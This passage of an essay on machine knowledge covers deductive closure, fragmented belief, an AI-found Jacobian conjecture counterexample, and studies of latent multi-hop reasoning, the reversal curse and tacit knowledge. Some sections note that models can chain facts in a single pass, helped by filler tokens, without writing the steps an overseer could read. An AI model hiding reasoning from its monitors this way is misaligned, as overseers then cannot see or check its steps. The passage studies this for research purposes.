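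Steiner objects that Kirsh defines explicitness by ease of access, which concerns what a system can do with information, when explicitness should concern how the information is present. A state in one specialised part of the mind may have effects even if the rest of the mind can't access it. Defining explicitness by access also treats information that someone could retrieve now the same as information they are retrieving now, which blurs the line between dispositional and occurrent states. Steiner's own definition requires a distinct structure whose occurrence at that time has the function of carrying the information. The structure may be spread over many neurons and share some of them with other structures, but it can't coincide completely with another. By this definition, the fact about Ottawa isn't explicit while it is only in a model's weights, where the same numbers help store many facts,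 but it becomes explicit when a prompt brings it into the activations.

Steiner's definition has the advantage, as an account of representation, of separating storage from use. It is less convincing as an objection to measuring knowledge by access. People know their own addresses while they are asleep, and it seems right that a theory of knowledge should count information they could retrieve. Kirsh's measure can rank the six cases by the effort needed to access the information, but it lacks a cut-off for how much effort is too much.

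### One trivial step at a time

There is an argument that no such cut-off exists. It doesn't need possible worlds, and each of its premises looks harmless:

1. The model knows some starting facts, such as the multiplication tables and how place value works.
2. If an agent knows certain facts, and a single trivial inference leads from them to another fact, the agent knows that fact too.
3. A chain of trivial inferences leads from the starting facts to any theorem that has a proof.
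4. So the model knows every such theorem.

The chain of steps for 26 × 37 might begin by splitting it into 20 × 37 and 6 × 37. Twice 37 is 74, so 20 × 37 is 740. Six thirties are 180 and six sevens are 42, so 6 × 37 is 222. Adding 740 and 222 gives 962. It would be strange to say that someone knows both 740 and 222 but doesn't know their sum, and just as strange to deny that they know the result of any earlier step. So the person knew that 26 × 37 = 962 before starting. The same argument works equally well for a proof of a thousand pages.

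The argument has the same form as the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never turns a heap into something that isn't a heap. The second premise is also ambiguous. Someone who knows 740 and 222 is plausibly in a position to know their sum, but it is less plausible that they already know it, and the argument works only if this stronger claim holds at every step.

Another weakness is that the argument counts only the inferences in the finished derivation, not the work of finding them. This is hard to see in the short sum, because long multiplication fixes each next step. Suppose the two primes in the hard factorisation have about 309 digits each. Anyone who has them can confirm the factorisation by long multiplication, with about 95,000 one-digit products, which a computer finishes in an instant. That derivation is fairly short and every step is trivial, but finding it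 among an astronomical number that lead nowhere is infeasible. An agent that could take every correct step when shown it may therefore have no practical way to reach the end.

#### Denying closure

Someone who rejects the second premise can say that an agent knows a consequence only after drawing it. This fits well with the closure principle that John Hawthorne defends in *Knowledge and Lotteries* (2004), which says that a person who knows p, competently deduces q from it and so comes to believe q, while still knowing p, comes to know q. The principle explains how proofs extend knowledge without making anyone omniscient, because the person has to do the deducing. There is also no puzzle about where the chain of known consequences breaks, since it breaks at the first step that nobody has taken.

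If only represented facts count as knowledge, agents know less than most people would say. Someone who knows that Ottawa is in Canada and that Canada is in North America wouldn't know that Ottawa is in North America if they had never considered it. Similarly, a predictor that represents the diamond and the walls of the vault wouldn't know whether the diamond is inside until it had worked that out. An overseer who asked only for what the model knew in this sense could fail to learn whether the diamond is in the vault, which is what the owners wanted to find out.

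#### Treating knowledge as a matter of degree

Each trivial step needed to derive a fact could instead make it count as slightly less known, as each missing grain makes a pile slightly less of a heap. If an agent can make mistakes, its confidence in a conclusion should fall with each step, and after many steps it can be very low even if the agent should be confident in each inference. For example, if every step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a chain of ten steps is free of error about 90% of the time and a chain of a hundred only about 37%.

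Working out an answer can also take time and effort. Alignment researchers discussing the SmartVault have distinguished three levels of difficulty in answering a question. At the first, a person can answer at once, as with 2 × 4, the capital of Canada, or whatever is in plain view. At the second, the answer takes seconds or minutes of thought, as with the product of 26 and 37 or the number of US states whose names begin with M. At the third, a person could describe a method for finding the answer but will never find it in practice, as with the factors of the 2,048-bit number or the contents of an encrypted document.

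These levels match ordinary judgments fairly well, but there is no sharp line between the last two, because multiplications can get longer one digit at a time until nobody would finish them in a lifetime. The levels also depend on who is answering, since a powerful AI might see immediately what a person needs an hour to work out. They also depend on what the agent has already worked out. Adding up all the prime numbers below 100,000 takes a long time, but someone who already has the total for the primes below 99,999 only needs to check whether 99,999 is prime. Its digits add up to 45, so it is divisible by 3, and the two totals are the same.

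The same researchers picture an agent's knowledge as a net of questions, in which each question draws on the answers to simpler ones. "Is the diamond in the vault?", for example, draws directly on "Where is the diamond?" and "Where are the walls?" Abram Demski's L-knowledge, a definition based on computation, puts a number on how far a question is from the answers it draws on. We can then compare questions, but someone still has to choose the largest distance that counts as knowledge.

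#### Making knowledge relative to a task

The remaining reply is that it makes no sense to ask whether an agent has a piece of information without saying what for. Robert Stalnaker argued in *Inquiry* (1984) that one person can have several separate belief states that guide different actions, and that reasoning often consists of bringing them together. The driver's belief about the holiday might guide her choice of radio programme while a separate state guides her choice of route. Stalnaker kept Hintikka's idea that the content of a belief is a set of possible worlds, so he had to explain how anyone can learn mathematics when every mathematical truth holds in every possible world. He suggested that people learn something about sentences, for instance that "26 × 37 = 962" expresses a truth. But this follows from the rules of the notation, which the person already knows, so the explanation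 again depends on information that the person has not brought together.

Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo developed the idea in "Fragmentation and Information Access" (2021). They describe a state of mind with a table that lists the information available for each purpose. Many people can't think of an English word that ends in "mt" but immediately agree that "dreamt" is one. Their table has this information in the row for checking a word but not in the row for producing one. The program that can multiply but not factor has the same kind of table. On this account, logical deduction can make information available for a new purpose.

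A person may also have enough of an answer to reject a wrong one without having the rest. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reports an example from the mathematician Kevin Buzzard. If someone tells him that 131 × 137 is four million, he can reject it without a calculator, because the product of two odd numbers is never even. Similarly, a person can reject 961 as the value of 26 × 37 before working out the product, because 26 is even and 961 is odd.

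This reply explains the most cases. It also answers the step-by-step argument without claiming that any trivial step is impossible, because each step can make information available for one purpose but not for others. But it doesn't provide a single list of what an agent knows, so an overseer would need to decide which purposes matter. If the purposes are defined too narrowly, the table may only record which questions the agent answers correctly.

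### The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

In July 2026 an AI model helped to settle the Jacobian conjecture, a question for which an answer was hard to find but easy to check. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how the map stretches or shrinks space around each point. Wherever the determinant isn't zero, the map can be reversed nearby. The conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, held that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the whole map. One counterexample would refute it.

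According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026), the mathematician Levent Alpöge, of Anthropic and Harvard, used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to find one after his friend Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, suggested the problem. The map takes (x, y, z) to the three numbers

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),

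2x − 3x²y − x³z.

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so no map can reverse it. A reader can check any of these values by hand. At the second point, for example, the last expression is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified the example in the proof-checking system Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement.

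Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) calls the verification extremely quick but says that brute force would be highly unlikely to find such a map. The map has degree seven, so its Jacobian determinant could have had degree as high as 18, and roughly 1,300 coefficients have to vanish for the determinant to be constant. Three general polynomials of degree seven in three variables have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each.

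Hintikka's logic implies that Fable 5 knew the conjecture was false before it searched, and that Keller knew this in 1939, because its falsity is a mathematical truth. The step-by-step argument leads to the same conclusion, since working out the determinant and the three values takes only routine algebra. But neither the logic nor the argument explains what the search achieved.

A direct question would probably have produced the opposite answer. Cook (2026) recounts in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* that, shortly after the announcement, he asked Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture before the counterexample. Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample and that the problem was still open. Cook doesn't say which version he used, and a model whose training data predated the result could hardly have recalled it. The exchange is evidence about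 what the model had stored or could conclude quickly, but it provides little evidence about what a long search could reach.

The counterexample can be reached without advanced mathematics. Van den Essen (2026), who had worked on the problem since 1985, found it unclear how the AI had arrived at the map, and in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* he looked for a route without AI. He started from the polynomial x + x²y + x³z, chose the simplest option at each step, and solved the resulting equations. The map he reached is essentially Alpöge's. But he already had Alpöge's example, and a former student had pointed out the feature of its third component that suggested where to begin. He had previously assumed that extending the simpler polynomial x + x²y to a counterexample in three dimensions was too much to hope for. His derivation shows that a mathematician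 could have carried out the steps, but in forty years on the problem he had not known which ones to choose.

News that the Jacobian conjecture was false made further discoveries easier. Harm Derksen, van den Essen and Wenhua Zhao had shown in 2017 that the conjecture would follow from the Gaussian moments conjecture, which concerns averages of polynomials whose variables follow a bell curve. Once the Jacobian conjecture was known to be false, it followed trivially that the Gaussian moments conjecture was false too, but finding an explicit counterexample took more work. *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro constructed one in four variables after a person told it that the Jacobian conjecture was false and asked whether a small counterexample might therefore exist. It had no other human help. Claude Fable 5 was shown that example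 and then found one in three variables. In Hintikka's logic, these models already knew that the Jacobian conjecture was false, because that is a mathematical truth, so the news could not have given them any information.

Judged by what the models could use, it gave them a good deal of information, and the same standard gives the best answer for Fable 5. Before the search, Fable 5 could have checked the map if someone had supplied it, but it could not yet produce the map or give a sound reason to think the conjecture was false. In the ordinary sense, then, it didn't know. That conclusion would need revising if the model had represented the essential structure of the example from the start and only needed time to write it out. The published result doesn't show whether it had. Nobody knew beforehand whether the answer could be found with some thought or would never be found. A complete list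 of what Fable 5 could work out when Anthropic released it in June 2026 would have included the counterexample, but the only evident way to discover that was to find the counterexample.

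## Experiments on facts that language models could derive

Derivations much smaller than the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture are easier to study. Researchers can check that a model has two facts, ask a question whose answer follows from them, and compare the model's immediate answer with its answer after writing a chain of thought. The facts are usually simple, such as who married whom, so a wrong answer probably means that the model failed to combine them.

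### Two facts in one forward pass

A person asked "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" would probably think of Texas first and then of Austin. Researchers call this a two-hop question because one fact leads from Dallas to Texas and another from Texas to Austin. A model that immediately answers "Austin" may have taken both steps within a forward pass, or Dallas and Austin may have appeared together so often in its training data that it could skip Texas.

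In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for the middle step in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They approximated the model's calculation with a second network built from 30 million features, which are units that often respond to one recognisable idea. They then traced which features strengthened which others. Features for Dallas strengthened features for Texas. The Texas features, together with features for "capital", strengthened the features that lead the model to output "Austin".

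The researchers then intervened in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed Texas and activated features for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence, of the same sort as the altered Othello board, that the answer depended on a representation of the state. The answer may have been merely computable before the prompt arrived, but the model represented it by the end of the forward pass.

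The trace also contained a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that worked alongside the two steps. Lindsey and colleagues chose this example from their successes, and their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. *ADAG* (2026) cites work by Arora and colleagues that found very similar steps in a model other than Claude, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

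Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how common the two steps are in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* They gave three LLaMA-2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the first step is to identify Stevie Wonder and the second is to recall his mother. To test the first step, they checked whether the activations pointed more strongly to Stevie Wonder when the prompt mentioned "Superstition" than when it mentioned another song, such as "Thriller". This happened about 70% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. To test the second step, they artificially strengthened that signal and checked whether the model's answer moved closer to the one it gives when asked directly about Stevie Wonder's mother. It did in 60% of cases.

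Both hops worked together in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. The rate varied widely by question type, and was above 80% for up to 23% of the types. Larger models were better at the first hop but hardly any better at the second.

None of this shows how often models get such questions right by combining facts. According to the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026), one study found that performance fell by nearly a factor of three when researchers removed questions that a model could answer by direct association.

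### Teaching a model the premises

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, ruled out such shortcuts by inventing the facts. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay comes from a city called Showing. They trained four models (Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o) on 693 such pairs of facts. For 450 pairs, the training also included the two-hop question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", and its answer, so that the models could learn to answer such questions. They then tested the models on the two-hop questions for the other 243 pairs.

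The models recalled the separate facts perfectly. They did well on the two-hop questions with a chain of thought, but no better than chance without one.

One possible explanation is that the layers storing Hay's birthplace come before the layers that identify Hay as Russ's spouse. Because a network's layers run in a fixed order, the model would then identify Hay too late to look up the birthplace. But if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by chance. The researchers also trained Llama to store the first facts in its early layers and the second facts in later ones, and it still failed. They suspect that the model learns to produce "Hay" as an output, in a form that can't start another look-up. When the model writes "Hay" in a chain of thought, the name becomes an input, so the model can use it to look up the birthplace.

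Results were better when the two facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt, and when only one fact was new. In the last case, the researchers taught Llama invented facts about fictional people, for example that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and then asked who created her favourite language. Llama had to recall the language's creator from its original training. It recalled the new facts more than 99% of the time and the old ones about 65% of the time, and it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without a chain of thought. If it had combined the facts whenever it recalled both, it would have scored near 64%.

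Models can combine separately learned facts within a forward pass, though the model tested here usually didn't. Balesni and colleagues could not explain why including one fact from the model's original training makes such a difference. Until someone can, a model's failure to combine newly taught facts is weak evidence about whether it can combine facts from its original training.

More recent models do much better on ordinary facts. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, wrote questions that link facts people rarely mention together. One asks for the motto of the US state whose position in the order of joining the union matches the atomic number of selenium. Selenium is element 34 and Kansas was the 34th state, so the answer is "Ad astra per aspera". Google's Gemini 3 Pro gets this right without reasoning in text. Overall, it correctly answered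 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions, compared with 9.7% and 3.9% for GPT-4, from 2023. Every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions.

Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so Greenblatt had to prompt it to answer directly and count any visible reasoning as a failure. There is a small chance that it sometimes reasoned without showing it, which would make its scores too high. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which doesn't have this problem, scored 31% on two hops and 7% on three. Scores rose quickly between GPT-4 and these models, so these results probably understate what the newest models can do.

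The main obstacle seems to be retrieving facts from the weights one after another. When the prompt contained tables of all the facts needed, and repeated both the tables and the question, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered all of the two- and three-hop questions and more than 75% of the four-hop questions.

### Reversing a stored fact

Some conclusions need only one premise: if Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*, then the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) invented this composer and other celebrities, and trained GPT-3 on 30 different wordings of each fact. When the training text gave the description before the name, the model could produce the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time.

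When the training facts put the name first, the model's accuracy was 50.0% in the trained order and 0.0% in reverse. It assigned the right name no more probability than a random one, so its outputs showed no sign of the reversed fact.

GPT-4 had a milder form of the problem with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when asked to name the parent's child in the resulting pairs, it succeeded only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This comparison is less certain than the one with invented facts, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training data contained, and its training may have made it less likely to identify private individuals.

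A model can fail in this way without being bad at logic. GPT-4 can easily infer that B is A when the prompt states that A is B. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) adds that exchanging A and B isn't always valid. For example, "Ottawa is a city" doesn't imply that a city is Ottawa. A fair test has to use the proper inverse of a relation, such as "child of" for "parent of".

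Reversal failures seem to be caused by the order of words in training. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) separated the effect of order from any misunderstanding of the relation and found that order was responsible. Training on both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly identical. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) proposed a similar remedy, training on each text both forwards and backwards while keeping names intact. They point out that even the whole internet won't contain both orders for every fact, because most facts are rare.

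The reversal curse has less effect on models that don't learn strictly from left to right. In one test in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model with a different training objective from Llama's, scored about 80%, while Llama scored 0%. The reversal curse is therefore best read as a finding about one way of training.

A chain of thought can sometimes get around the problem by turning a reverse question into a series of forward ones. GPT-4 struggled to produce the sentence before a given sentence in a book, but for the Bible it could recall the given verse's number, subtract one, and recall the verse with that number. Similarly, a model that happened to generate Tom Cruise's name could confirm that his mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer. Generating the name is the hard part, just as the factors of a large number are hard to find but easy to check.

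In Hintikka's logic, knowing that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother is the same as knowing that he is her son, because both are true in exactly the same possible worlds. Elga and Rayo's table describes GPT-4 better, because the information is in the row for naming his mother but missing from the row for naming her son. Even when a model has stored a fact, it may be able to use it only for certain questions. Ottawa is an easy case partly because so many texts mention the city and its country in both orders.

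### Simple operations on a stored fact

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied questions that need one stored fact and one trivial operation. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. One of these people, Anya Briar Forger, was born on October 2, 1996 and studied communications. The models could give almost every person's date of birth and field of study.

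The researchers then trained the models further on questions such as whether someone was born in an even-numbered month. They used up to half of the people for this and tested the models on the other half. They also gave each of 100 fields of study an arbitrary "luckiness" score from 0 to 99, which the models had to learn from the questions. In a second version, half of the training examples included a written hint that stated the relevant fact before the answer. For Anya's month of birth, the hint was "October".

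The table gives the results after training on questions about 50,000 people. The third column is for models that trained and answered without hints, and the last column is for models that wrote the hint first.

| Question | Guessing | Answering at once | Writing the fact first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was this person born in an even month? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Was the first person born in a later month than the second? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
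| Is the first person's field luckier than the second's? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| By how many points is it luckier? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

The high score in the first row took tens of thousands of examples, though the models only had to learn which of twelve months are even. With 10,000 examples, they scored 75.9%. In the bottom two rows, a model that first wrote down the two fields could compare them almost perfectly, so it had learned both the fields and the scores. When it had to answer at once, it could hardly compare them at all. Practice with hints didn't help much when the models later had to answer without them.

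Allen-Zhu and Li also found that a model could give a full date of birth and still have trouble giving only the year. The month and day came first in the training text, and the model apparently had to produce them before it could give the year.

GPT-4 showed the same weakness. The test used Wikipedia biographies of people whose birth dates GPT-4 could give 99% of the time, and asked which of two people was born first. GPT-4 was right 71.1% of the time for people born between 1900 and 1950, but only 52.3% of the time for those born between 1900 and 1910, which is close to guessing. Writing out the dates first corrected the errors. But when the prompt contained two numbers up to 12, GPT-4 could tell immediately whether their sum was even.

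Allen-Zhu and Li now look too pessimistic in suggesting that these limitations might be inherent to such models and hard to overcome by making them bigger. Greenblatt asked recent models to add, without a chain of thought, the atomic number of an element to the age at which a famous person died. Gemini 3 Pro gave the right total 91.5% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so 85.1% of the time. Adding differs from comparing, but both require a model to take two facts from its weights and operate on them before producing any text.

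Adding a small step to a question that combines facts can still make it much harder for a model. In 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that models would keep struggling with such questions, and proposed two as a test. The answer to the first is the atomic number of uranium plus Euler's age at death, which is 92 + 76 = 168. Claude Opus 4.5 got it right in all 128 attempts. The answer to the second is the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube, which is 76 + 6 = 82, or lead. Opus 4.5 got it wrong in all 128 attempts, while Gemini 3 Pro was right about 80% of the time.

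### Rules that no training example states

In the experiments so far, models failed to draw a conclusion from one or two facts that they could recite. But they can draw a conclusion from thousands of examples, none of which states it, even though this seems harder.

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, trained GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between known cities and places labelled only with codes such as "City 50337". City 50337 was Paris, but no training document named it, and none of the known cities was within 2,000 kilometres of it. The researchers then asked the model what City 50337 was, without giving it any distances in the prompt or letting it reason in text. On average over five hidden cities, the model gave the right name 56% of the time. When asked to choose a typical local food from a list that included foods from neighbouring countries, it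 gave the right one an average probability of 57%.

Other tasks gave similar results. Models that had seen only pairs of inputs and outputs from an unnamed function, such as 19 and 6, could often write its definition, which in this case was to divide by three and round down. They could also work out inputs from outputs. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the reversal problem does not arise here because the functions are simple and the models already know how to invert them.

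In the coin task, the models had to tell a 70% chance of heads from an 80% chance, which would take an ideal observer at least 122 tosses to do with 90% confidence. No single model was very accurate, but models trained on the 80% coin gave more probability to the answer "80%" than models trained on the 70% coin did. This difference was enough to classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models correctly. The models did poorly when the examples came from a mixture of two functions, though still better than guessing.

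The model probably learned City 50337's identity during training, rather than working it out when asked by recalling a few distances and comparing them. The researchers tested this indirectly by putting up to 200 of the training documents in the prompt, and GPT-3.5 failed at the city task. If it can't infer the city in one pass from distances in the prompt, it is unlikely to do so from distances it has to recall. The weights therefore probably contained something that tied City 50337 to Paris, which would make the fact a stored one even though nobody ever told it to the model.

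Exactly what the weights contain is an open question. Training might have produced a separate association between the two names, or it might have made "City 50337" work like "Paris" throughout the network, with no separate record that they are the same place. The model would give the same answers to most questions in either case.

A model can find Paris in thousands of distances and yet not connect Russ to Showing, plausibly because training rewards the first conclusion and not the second. Treating City 50337 as Paris helps a model predict the distances, but working out where Russ's spouse was born doesn't help it predict that Russ married Hay or where Hay was born. If this explanation is right, models tend to draw conclusions during training when those conclusions help with the training task, and draw the others only when asked.

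### Recall that takes reasoning

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking to Recall* that reasoning helps models a great deal in recalling facts that can't be worked out from the question, such as an obscure person's birthplace. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and off, on two sets of 1,000 factual questions, most of which ask for a single fact. They counted how many questions each model answered correctly at least once in up to 100 attempts. Reasoning raised this number for every model on both sets and in some cases nearly doubled it. They saw no sign that it helped more with complex questions than with simple ones.

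To find out why, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original reasoning. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the extra length contributed to the gain. On the first set, the benefit grew until the repeated text reached about 2,000 tokens, then declined.

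Filler never helped as much as real reasoning. The reasoning often listed facts related to the question. The researchers collected these facts, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning switched off. This restored most of the benefit of reasoning. However, the model was more likely to answer wrongly when the facts it had recalled while reasoning were false.

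*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that leading models could access 10–20% of facts only through reasoning. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded and 5–15% of those they hadn't. The paper concludes that reasoning mainly helps a model find what it has stored, since a single fact doesn't have to be deduced from others. This fits the earlier evidence of hidden factual knowledge, in which a probe could pick out answers that a model never gave.

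These results make it hard to distinguish stored facts from derived ones. According to Audi, a person only has to retrieve a dispositional belief, whereas a disposition to believe requires forming a new belief. But here a model retrieves a fact the same way it would derive one, by generating hundreds of tokens and using intermediate results, and it may go wrong if one of those results is false. The short sum, which a recent model can do at once, looks more like recall than this retrieval does.

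The origin of the information still gives some reason to separate them, since a birthplace that a model gives reliably must have come from its weights. But a single answer can involve both retrieval and inference. Suppose a model has stored the facts that a composer studied in Vienna and wrote songs in German. These facts may help it retrieve the composer's birthplace, or they may only make Austria a good guess. Models got some facts right without having encoded them, which suggests that they do some guessing or inference. An experimenter could learn more by changing the related facts and checking whether the answer changes as an inference from them would.

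How much a model can recall also depends on how well it has learned to search its memory. Four reasoning models in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) did not reason as well as they could on factual questions unless the prompt told them to think step by step. Training models further with rewards for correct answers improved their performance. A model that fails to recall a fact even with a chain of thought may therefore still have it.

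### One pass or the whole procedure

Balesni and colleagues' models could not immediately answer where Russ's spouse came from, but with the same weights they could after writing the spouse's name, "Hay". Whether the model knew the answer depends on what "the model" refers to. If it means the network in a single forward pass, the model did not know. If it means the network together with its chain of thought, the model could reach the answer by first writing one short sentence. The failure of a single pass therefore doesn't show that the whole procedure lacks the knowledge.

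Limiting a model to a single pass doesn't fix how much computation it gets. Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question, which give no information about the answer. Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions, even though the model wrote nothing before its answer. The longer prompt gave the network more positions at which to calculate, although the number of successive layers stayed the same. So how much a model "knows in one pass" can depend on how much meaningless text follows the question.

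The whole procedure is no easier to define, since a chain of thought can be ten tokens long or a hundred thousand. A claim about what a model can derive is clearer if it includes the procedure, for example "in one pass, with 300 filler tokens" or "with up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning". The right choice depends on how people use the model. Someone who relies on a model's immediate answers needs to know what it can do in one pass. If a model works on a task for hours and writes as it goes, its limits in one pass are a poor guide to what it will find out.

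The single pass also matters for oversight, which is why Balesni and colleagues studied it. If a model has to write down each intermediate step, an overseer can read the steps. Gemini 3 Pro can get from selenium to the motto of Kansas without writing anything about Kansas, so an overseer would not see that step in its output.

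## Knowledge spread across many heuristics

When Gemini 3 Pro gets from selenium to the motto of Kansas, it presumably represents Kansas somewhere in its activations, where a researcher with the right tools could look for it. Some of the knowledge that guides a model's behaviour may not be represented anywhere in this way. A model can act as if it followed a rule because many small heuristics together produce the same behaviour, even though none of them contains the rule.

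### The queen that comes out early

Dennett's chess example comes from "A Cure for the Common Code?", his review of Jerry Fodor's book *The Language of Thought*. The designer of a chess program complained to him about a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because opponents could plan to harass the queen from the first few moves. But none of the program's many explicit representations meant anything like "bring the queen out early".

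In "Styles of Mental Representation" (1983), Dennett distinguished three ways for a system to represent information. Information is explicit if a physical item in the system stands for it and the system can read that item, as with a number in a spreadsheet cell. It is implicit if it follows logically from explicit information. It is tacit if it is part of how the system works. A pocket calculator, for example, gives 5 for 2 + 3 without storing that sum or any axioms that imply it.

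On this scheme, the queen rule is tacit, while the answer to the vault question and the prime factors of the 2,048-bit number are implicit. Dennett called implicit information "potentially explicit" if the system can derive it, which is true of the vault answer but not of the factors.

Every system needs some tacit information. A chess player who looked up how a knight moves would still need to know how to apply the rule. If that knowledge were another stored rule, they would need to know how to apply that one too, and so on. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, uses this argument against the idea that a long enough list of a network's features would describe everything the network does. A network could represent the chessboard explicitly but have only a collection of circuits for moving the knight. DeepMind's chess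 program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because a search 200 moves deep found that it led to better positions. Some variable presumably records the choice, but the reasons may not be recorded anywhere except in the whole search.

Calling the queen rule a belief lets an opponent predict the program without reading its code, but the opponent may also expect other things that usually come with a belief. *Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) describes several mechanisms that could produce the habit of bringing the queen out early. One program considers its lowest-rated pieces first and turns to the queen only if no other piece has an aggressive enough move. Few moves are aggressive early in a game, so the program moves its queen too soon. Another program tries to control the centre of the board with poor tactics, which good opponents exploit until only the queen can protect its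 knights. Cummins remarks that early queen deployment is then really the opponents' goal. Against a beginner who didn't press the attack, this second program might leave its queen at home, which we wouldn't expect of a player who believed in bringing it out early.

Cummins also imagines a program with an actual instruction to deploy the queen if it is early in the game. He says that even this program does not believe it should do so, because it carries out the instruction without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches when pulled. The program does represent the positions of the pieces and can reason from them. For Cummins, knowledge and belief require a representation that can serve as a premise in reasoning and be assessed against evidence.

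Trained networks complicate the second requirement. If a network loses games after bringing its queen out early, further training will probably weaken the habit, so the habit responds to evidence even if nothing in the network represents it. But the training process makes that correction, and during a game the network can't reconsider a rule it has no way to represent. The queen rule therefore still falls short of an ordinary belief. Calling it a belief is safest as shorthand for predicting the program's moves in games like those people have already watched.

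### A hundred dispositions or twenty

The philosopher Gareth Evans similarly distinguished beliefs from a speaker's grasp of grammar. Someone who believes that a food is poisonous can use that belief in countless ways, such as avoiding the food, keeping it away from their family, or eating tiny amounts in the hope of becoming resistant. A rat that once fell ill after eating the food only avoids it. Evans argued that a speaker's grasp of grammar is limited in much the same way. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) quotes a passage in which he points out that speakers use this grasp only to speak and understand, and cannot combine it with their other beliefs to form new ones.

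Evans nevertheless thought that claims about tacit knowledge could be right or wrong. He took them to be about a speaker's dispositions, which Wright (1986) describes as dispositions to form beliefs about the meanings of sentences. To show how one set of dispositions could differ from another, Evans imagined a language with only 10 names and 10 predicates, in which each of the 100 possible sentences joins one name to one predicate. If "a" names John and "F" means "is bald", then "Fa" means that John is bald.

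One speaker of a language with 100 sentences has a separate disposition for each sentence. Another has 20 dispositions, one for each name and each predicate, and combines them. Both understand all 100 sentences, and you couldn't tell them apart by talking with them in that language.

An injury could distinguish the two speakers. If the second speaker loses the disposition for "a", all ten sentences about John become unintelligible, while the other 90 are unaffected. The first speaker can lose "Fa" and keep the other nine sentences about John. Learning also affects them differently. If someone introduces an eleventh name and explains one sentence that contains it, the second speaker can work out whom the name refers to and then understand all ten sentences with that name, while the first speaker has learned only the sentence that was explained.

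Martin Davies, who developed the test, imagined a case in which it gives the wrong result. A speaker stores the 100 meanings separately, in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells with one row for each name and one column for each predicate. Nutrients reach the cells along the rows and columns. If the supply to John's row fails, the speaker loses all ten sentences about John together, just as the speaker with 20 dispositions would, even though the sentences share nothing in this speaker's memory except a nutrient supply.

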